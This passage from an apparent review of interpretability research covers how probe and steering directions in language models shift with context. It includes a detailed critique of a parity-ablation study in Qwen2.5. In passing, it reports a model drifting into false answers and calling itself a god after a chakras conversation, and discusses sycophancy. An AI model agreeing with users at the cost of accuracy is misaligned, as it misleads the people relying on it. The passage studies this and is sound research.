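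In the same study, David and Fomin arranged everyday nouns in a tree and asked about them in 36 different ways. The form of the question accounted for 97% of the variation in position. Changing the question mostly shifted the whole tree, and the nouns roughly kept their places within it.

### Statements that change sides

A conversation can have a similar effect without stating any rule. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions for factuality and ethics, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. For factuality, they wrote yes/no questions, half of which had the correct answer "yes", and gave the model each question once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". They trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the answer token to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their main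 measure was the margin, the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one, summed over a set of questions.

In the simplest test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After two examples, the margin on new science questions was negative, meaning that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The ethics direction also reversed. The probes may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to distinguish true answers from false ones in both.

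The new direction still failed in some longer conversations. In one, a user and a model discussed whether the model was conscious. In another, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but changed little for basic science questions. The activations for particular statements had moved to the other side of a direction that still worked for most topics. If the whole space had rotated, the margin for the science questions would have reversed too.

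The model's answers changed along with its activations. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0% after that conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe may therefore have been tracking the answer that suits the model's current role.

Several further tests support this explanation. In a scripted argument between two language models, the activations switched sides each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they covered similar topics. The consciousness conversation had a similar effect whether Gemma had written its own side or the researchers had replayed someone else's text. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and barely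 visible in the 4B version.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". Steering along this direction made "yes" more likely on the chakras questions when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect in both settings. The experiment shows that a steering vector can have opposite effects in different contexts, but not whether the model uses the factuality direction, which came from a different token.

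### Sentiment in different tones

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activation for a negative text from the activation for a positive one in the same tone. If tone merely shifted every activation by the same vector, this subtraction would cancel the shift. They used 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a change to a restaurant booking. Each event had a positive and a negative version in four tones and for four audiences. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters.

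The average difference between positive and negative texts had almost the same direction for new events, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. Yet removing this shared direction from the difference between a single pair of texts typically left 83 to 91% of its length. Both can hold because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one event. Much of what remains may come from differences in wording.

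Some of the remainder depended on tone and audience, however. Du and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional subspace to the average remainders for the four tones, and another for the four audiences. They then erased each subspace from the differences for new events and measured how well the tones or audiences could still be told apart, combining three scores. The table gives the range across the three models:

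| Subspace erased | Share of the measured effect left |
|---|---|
| Fitted to tone or audience | 0.456–0.644 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | 0.972–0.993 |
| Random | 1.000 |

The shuffled labels are a more useful control than the three random directions, which contain only about 0.1% of a typical vector's squared length. About half of the effect survived the erasure, so the three erased dimensions don't hold all the information about tone and audience. The erasure changed stored activations rather than a running model, so it can't show whether the model uses this information.

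A separate steering test gives some evidence that changing a model's activations can change the tone of its text while keeping the sentiment. Du and colleagues steered Llama toward another tone by adding a vector to its activations, after removing the sentiment direction from that vector. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o judged the steered text the better match for the target tone 92.8% of the time, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the requested sentiment. The added vector was about three quarters as long as the activation, so the test doesn't show how large the effect is in normal use.

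### The best direction depends on the prompt

The direction that best controls a concept also seems to vary with context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined 50 concepts in four models. For each context, they calculated which small change to the activation would most favour words related to the concept. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction.

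A fixed steering vector can still work when the best direction varies by context. Suppose each context's best direction combines a shared direction with a part specific to that context. If the best directions for different contexts have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, the shared direction has a cosine of √0.2, or about 0.45, with each one. That may be enough for a moderate effect in many contexts. But in tests on ordinary web text, steering where the alignment was poor sometimes made the concept's words less likely.

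The effect of adding a direction also depends on the token where it is added. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for green. The output was over three times as sensitive to changes at the last token as at earlier ones, but adding the direction at the word "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer as adding it at the last token, because the direction was much better aligned at "green".

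Further training can move a direction even if the prompts stay the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3 0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of 0.453 with its counterpart in the trained model, but a new probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. The direction may not represent reasoning, since a classifier that used only word frequencies was 96% accurate. The result is clearer evidence against reusing an old direction after training.

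### Ablating a concept that has moved

The cosine between the old and new directions determines how much an old ablation can remove. Suppose two classes differ by a vector of length 1 in the new context, and this vector has a cosine of c with the old direction. Deleting the old direction removes a component of length c and leaves a difference of length √(1 − c²):

| Cosine with the old direction | Difference left after deletion |
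|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 |

If the ablated direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with the concept's direction in the new context, the ablation removes little of the concept. Unchanged behaviour may then mean only that the concept's direction has changed. Even at a cosine of 0.95, a new probe or a later layer could still recover the concept from the component that remains, if activations within each class vary little along that component.

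The refit check can detect this problem if researchers run it on the same kind of prompt they use to test behaviour and first confirm that a probe can read the concept there. Showing that the old probe still works isn't enough, because the old probe also worked after the linear map in the four-number example, where the ablation left parity readable.

A drop in performance after ablation can also mislead. After the rotation in that example, deleting the old parity direction removes size, so a model that compares numbers would fail, and one might wrongly conclude that it needs parity. The shift creates the same risk as projecting the film reviews at 8 and 10 to zero. The parity coordinates are now 2 and 4, so setting them to the old mean of 0 moves every activation outside the new range. Using the new context's mean of 3 would avoid this.

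Researchers could also fit a direction in each of several contexts and delete them all together. This is less likely to miss the concept, but it removes more dimensions, so the random control has to match the larger subspace in size and variance. It can still miss the concept in contexts that the fitting prompts didn't cover, just as the factuality probe fitted with opposite-day prompts failed in a conversation about chakras.

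## The parity ablation experiment, step by step

To tell whether 37 is odd or even, a model has to separate it from 36 and 38, its closest neighbours in size. In March 2026, Zhang, Lin and Chen argued that a model can do this only by distorting its usual arrangement of numbers, so accounts based on straight directions must fail. One of the studies they challenge is *The Representational Geometry of Number*, which found a parity axis almost perpendicular to the size axis. Zhang, Lin and Chen's main causal evidence is an ablation that lowered accuracy on parity from 100% to 38.57%.

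The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since *The Representational Geometry of Number* acknowledged that parity prompts might bend the arrangement of number representations. It is still unclear whether a model needs more than a linear direction to sort odd numbers from even ones.

### What a prompt adds to a number

Zhang, Lin and Chen ran Qwen2.5 on the whole numbers from 1 to 200, with prompts at five task levels. Their results table covers four of the levels: judging size, judging parity, judging primality, and answering under social pressure.

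They measured how each prompt changes a number's activation and split that change into two parts. One part is common to all the numbers, and subtracting the average change is meant to remove it. The other part is specific to the number. From this they also removed any component along the number's own base activation, using the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which is the same kind of subtraction as deleting a direction. For each pair of numbers they then compared two cosine similarities:

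- S, between the two base activations
- U, between the two number-specific changes

A pair is "same-class" if both numbers have the same correct answer, as 36 and 38 do, and "cross-class" otherwise. The last two columns give the correlation between S and U.

| Task | U, same class | U, cross-class | Correlation, same class | Correlation, cross-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.64 | −0.20 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
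| Parity | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Primality | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Social pressure | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

In the first three tasks, the prompt shifts numbers with the same answer in similar directions and numbers with different answers in somewhat opposite directions. Zhang, Lin and Chen call this opposition "specific divergence" and describe it as a consequence of drawing a sharp boundary through a smooth arrangement. A measure of how much of the base structure remains was positive for both same-answer and different-answer pairs in every task. They conclude that the model preserves the overall arrangement while separating the classes.

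Two of their supporting checks are weaker than they seem. The first is that the number-specific change is perpendicular to the activation to within about 10⁻⁷, which they take as proof that the method is robust. Gram–Schmidt guarantees this, so the figure measures only rounding error. The second is a similarity of 0.82 between the changes for numerals and for English number words. This suggests that the change doesn't depend on spelling, but it doesn't show that the change belongs to an abstract number concept, because "37" and "thirty-seven" also lead to the same answer.

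### One straight direction gives the same signs

Suppose a parity prompt adds a vector c to every number's activation, plus p for even numbers and −p for odd ones. If there are equally many even and odd numbers, the average change is c. Subtracting it leaves p for 36 and 38, and −p for 37. If p is perpendicular to the base activations, the Gram–Schmidt step changes nothing. U is then 1 for every pair with the same parity and −1 for every pair with different parity, even though parity lies along a single straight line.

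Real changes also include a part specific to each number, which pulls both averages toward zero. The reported values for parity fit a typical change with 41% of its squared length along p, 17% along a vector that all the numbers still share, and 42% in unrelated directions. Same-class pairs then have a similarity of 0.17 + 0.41 = 0.58, and cross-class pairs 0.17 − 0.41 = −0.24. The table therefore can't rule out a straight direction, but this fit isn't evidence for one, because two adjustable shares can match almost any two averages.

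The table rules out an identical shift for every number, since subtracting the average would remove such a shift entirely. Zhang, Lin and Chen are also right that a parity prompt can change distances. If 36 and 37 start 1 apart along the size axis and p has length 1, they end up √5, or about 2.24, apart, while 36 and 38 remain 2 apart. But it is a mistake to treat this as a failure of linear accounts in general, because a linear code needs a direction that separates the classes, and it can have one whether or not the prompt preserves distances.

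That direction may already exist without the prompt. Fu and colleagues could read parity almost perfectly from the number vectors in eight pretrained models, before any context, and probes also worked on numbers made of several tokens. If a model starts with 0.1 along the parity direction for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, a linear map that multiplies that coordinate by 11 adds exactly 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. None of the eight models was a Qwen model, though, so someone would have to check this in Qwen2.5.

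The weaker separation for primes may also arise simply because only 46 of the numbers up to 200 are prime. The average change is therefore close to the average for the other 154, and subtracting it leaves those 154 with little class-specific change. Their similarities then depend mostly on what is particular to each number, so both average similarities would move toward zero even if primality had a perfectly straight direction. Zhang, Lin and Chen instead attribute the weaker separation to the irregular spacing of primes, which they say makes it hard to find one direction for all of them.

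### An equation that always holds

The theory's central equation is

U = λS + k

Zhang, Lin and Chen use it to divide a plot of U against S into zones. Pairs on the line U = S count as preserving the original geometry, and pairs with U below zero count as diverging.

An equation of this form follows from the split itself. Write the centred change for number i as

dᵢ = aᵢxᵢ + bᵢuᵢ

where xᵢ is the number's base activation scaled to length 1, and uᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Multiplying out the dot product for two numbers gives

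dᵢ · dⱼ = aᵢaⱼS + bᵢbⱼU + aᵢbⱼ(xᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢaⱼ(uᵢ · xⱼ)

Solving for U gives λ = −aᵢaⱼ / (bᵢbⱼ), and k collects all the other terms. This works for any vectors, including random ones. But 200 numbers form 19,900 pairs, each with its own λ and k, so the equation predicts no trend in the plot. A trend appears only if λ and k stay roughly constant across pairs, which is a separate claim about the model.

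In the table, S accounts for about 70% of the variation in U for same-class pairs in the size task, so numbers with similar base activations do change in similar ways. For cross-class pairs in the parity task, it accounts for only 17%. The 70% figure reflects a real regularity, but it would also arise if the prompt added a straight parity direction and a change that varied smoothly with size.

A negative U doesn't show distortion either. For example, two numbers with base activations (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) have an S of 0.28. A quarter turn about the third axis moves them to (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). The distance between them stays at 1.2, because rotation preserves distances. Yet U is −0.72, well within the range that is supposed to indicate divergence.

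### Averages that should cancel

If the researchers subtracted the exact average change, the remaining changes add up to zero, so their dot products must be slightly negative on average. The squared length of the sum equals the sum of the squared lengths plus twice the dot product of each pair. Since the sum is zero, the dot products must cancel the squared lengths. With 200 remaining changes of length 1, the average dot product between distinct changes is −1/199, or about −0.005.

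The table doesn't match this pattern. Weighting the two parity averages by the number of pairs of each kind gives about 0.17. In the social pressure task, both averages are above 0.3, so no weighting could bring the overall average near zero.

This isn't necessarily an error. U is a cosine, and dividing by length can stop the changes from cancelling out if a few long ones offset many short ones. The Gram–Schmidt step also does its own subtraction for each number. Or the average may have come from a different set of numbers. Whatever the cause, the numbers' changes still seem to share a component when U is calculated, which raises U for every pair. Whether a pair's U is above or below zero therefore depends partly on how much of the shared component is left.

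The gap between the same-class and cross-class averages is a safer measure, because a shared component raises both averages. The gap is 0.84 for size, 0.81 for parity, 0.53 for primality and 0.03 under social pressure.

### The comparison with social pressure

The gap of 0.03 supports the study's observation that prompts with social pressure barely separate the classes. Zhang, Lin and Chen go further and offer this weak separation as a geometric explanation of hallucination and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In their view, pressure stops the model from producing the necessary divergence.

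They also give a simpler explanation. The social pressure task has little to do with mathematics, so it may not lead Qwen2.5 to distinguish the numbers at all. If the model plans to agree with the user, it doesn't need to prepare different answers for 36 and 37, and the small gap could result from the decision to agree rather than cause it.

One could distinguish these by asking the same parity question with pressure, without pressure, and with a neutral remark of similar length as a control. If the model answers wrongly under pressure, adding the parity vector back at a middle layer would test whether the missing separation caused the error. The hallucination claim needs its own experiment, since none of the four tasks tests for made-up facts.

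### Subtracting the answer

Zhang, Lin and Chen ran the ablation at the last layer, just before the final normalisation. As the model answered, they subtracted the class-specific vector from the activation, using one vector for even numbers and another for odd numbers. They also tried subtracting the perpendicular component, which gave nearly the same geometry, with a similarity above 0.98.

To choose which vector to subtract, one has to know the correct answer. An edit of this kind can still be a sound way to erase a concept. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* considers two equally common classes whose means differ by δ, and proves that the smallest edit that defeats every linear probe is

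- h′ = h − δ/2 for one class,
- h′ = h + δ/2 for the other.

EleutherAI also warns that such an edit can leak the label, because the edit depends on the label. In early tests, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Qwen2.5 was not being trained during the ablation, so it couldn't have learned to use leaked labels.

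The larger problem is the layer. After the last layer, only normalisation and the unembedding remain. Apart from the rescaling, the model picks "even" over "odd" if

h · (u_even − u_odd) > 0

so the two classes must already lie on different sides of a flat boundary. Imagine three models that reach this point by different routes. One uses a straight parity direction throughout, another bends the number line, and another has memorised 200 separate answers. All three have to end with a difference along u_even − u_odd, and removing the class difference makes all three fail. As *LEACE* proves, once the class means are equal, no linear readout can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

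The drop from 100% therefore shows that the model can't output its answer without representing it. It provides almost no evidence about the shape of the parity representation at the layers where the model computes the answer. In the study's layer-by-layer measurements, odd and even numbers were furthest apart at layer 24 and moved closer together again near the output.

### Reading 38.57%

The abstract describes 38.57% as "chance levels", but the discussion treats it as worse than chance and calls it "adversarial functional paralysis". The right description depends on how many answers the researchers scored, and they don't report that number.

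The 38.57% accuracy can't come from scoring each of the 200 numbers once, because 77 correct answers would give 38.5% and 78 would give 39%. For samples of up to 200, only 27 of 70 and 54 of 140 round to 38.57%. If the sample was 70, the standard error at chance is 6.0 percentage points, so the result is 1.9 standard errors below 50%, which is compatible with guessing. With 140 answers, it would be 2.7 standard errors below, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both sample sizes are inferred from the rounding, not taken from the study.

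A model that gives the same answer every time could also score 38.57%, even though that accuracy looks like noisy guessing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves, for a simplified model, that deleting the whole contrast between two inputs gives both the average of their original scores when the deletion affects them symmetrically. Suppose the score for "even" minus the score for "odd" is 6 on even numbers and −4 on odd numbers. After the deletion, the difference is 1 on both, so the model always answers "even". It would then get every even number right and every odd number wrong, so if 27 of 70 numbers were even, its accuracy would be 38.57%.

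The ablation could also subtract too much. If even numbers sit at 1 along the parity direction and odd numbers at −1, subtracting 1.3 from the even numbers and adding 1.3 to the odd ones moves them to −0.3 and 0.3, which makes every answer wrong. Projecting out a fixed direction can't do this, because it moves both classes to the same coordinate.

Zhang, Lin and Chen suggest that without the class-specific vector, the model relies instead on the similarity between neighbours such as 2 and 3, which have opposite parity. That could happen after an edit in a middle layer, but after an edit at the last layer, no attention step or MLP remains that could compare a number with its neighbours. A count of how often the model answered "odd" and "even" for each class would do much to settle the question.

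The study reports no random control and no refit check. A suitable control would be to split the numbers into two arbitrary groups, fit group vectors in the same way, scale them to the length of the parity vectors and subtract them. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the drop would at least be specific to parity.

### Is orderly geometry a defence?

Zhang, Lin and Chen anticipate the objection that the ablation simply damaged the model. They argue that the intervention was a targeted reversal rather than random noise, because the activations didn't scatter. Cross-class pairs moved from below zero to between 0 and S, where they mixed with the same-class pairs.

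This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the ablation did random damage. But the same orderly pattern would remain after removing a straight parity direction. In the earlier breakdown, removing the 41% along p leaves 17% shared and 42% unrelated, so the similarity is 0.17 / 0.59, or about 0.29, for both same-class and cross-class pairs. The two kinds of pair would therefore have similar values above zero, as they did in the study.

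The plot also isn't an independent check, because the researchers subtracted the vectors that separated the classes and then measured whether the classes were still separate. They acknowledge that the subtraction is coarse and may create artefacts in parts of the activation they didn't examine, and that they can't trace its effect through particular attention heads or MLPs.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

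A better test would intervene before the model has finished its answer and apply the same rule to every number. Layer 24 is a natural upper limit because the classes are furthest apart there, and the study found almost no separation for parity before the middle layers. Several layers in between are worth testing, because in the pretrained models Jiang studied, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deleting the property did the most damage.

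The experiment needs three interventions at each layer:

1. Fit one parity direction v, the difference between the class means, on half of the numbers. On the other half, set the coordinate along v to its overall mean, as Srivastav did for language. Then run a refit check.
2. Do the same with random directions that hold about as much variance as v. Jiang accepted random directions within 20% of the probe's variance, and deleting them cost the networks almost nothing.
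3. Keep the parity coordinate and delete everything else that the prompt changed for the particular number, including any curvature.

For the last of these, let x be the number's activation under a neutral prompt, d the change that the parity prompt causes, and c the average change. The new activation is

h′ = x + c + ((d − c) · v)v

The ablation deletes the remainder but preserves the base arrangement, the common shift and each number's own coordinate along v. As a control, one could instead give each number the remainder of another, which preserves the remainder's typical size.

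| Intervention | If a straight direction is enough | If the model needs the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the parity direction | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Accuracy may fall too, since distortion can also separate the class means |
| Delete a matched random direction | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the direction, delete the rest of the change | Little change | Accuracy falls well below 100% |

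The last row is decisive, because both accounts allow accuracy to fall when the parity direction is removed. If accuracy falls there too, the cause could still be a linear change, such as a stretch along another direction. A follow-up could then delete only what a linear map from x can't explain. The researchers would have to fit that map on a few principal components and test it on new numbers, because a map fitted in thousands of dimensions would match all 200 points perfectly.

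An unchanged score in the first row might mean that the model rebuilt parity from the circle for the last digit. If so, a parity probe would fail right after the deletion but succeed a few layers later. Deleting the direction at all later layers up to 24, or deleting the last-digit circle as well, would test for this.

The layers where a deletion does the most damage can suggest how the model uses what was deleted. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) made a related comparison for arithmetic in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia, deleting either a linear probe's directions or a basis fitted to curved shapes. The curved basis had 61% of the probe's causal effect. In the study's running example, its effect after controlling for the number of deleted dimensions was weakest in Llama, at −0.40 logits (the model's raw scores) on average, and about twice as large in Pythia (−0.82) and GPT-J (−0.78).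 The damage didn't peak just before the output, as it should have if the curved shapes only helped the model read out a finished answer. For parity in Qwen2.5, a deletion that hurts only at the very end would point to the finished answer, while one that hurts around the middle would suggest that later layers use the direction to work the answer out.

Size comparisons on the same numbers would be a useful extra control. Parity is nearly perpendicular to size, so deleting parity should leave the model able to tell that 37 is larger than 36. Swapping the two halves would let each of the 200 numbers be scored once. The standard error at chance would then be 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a score of 38.57% from guessing.
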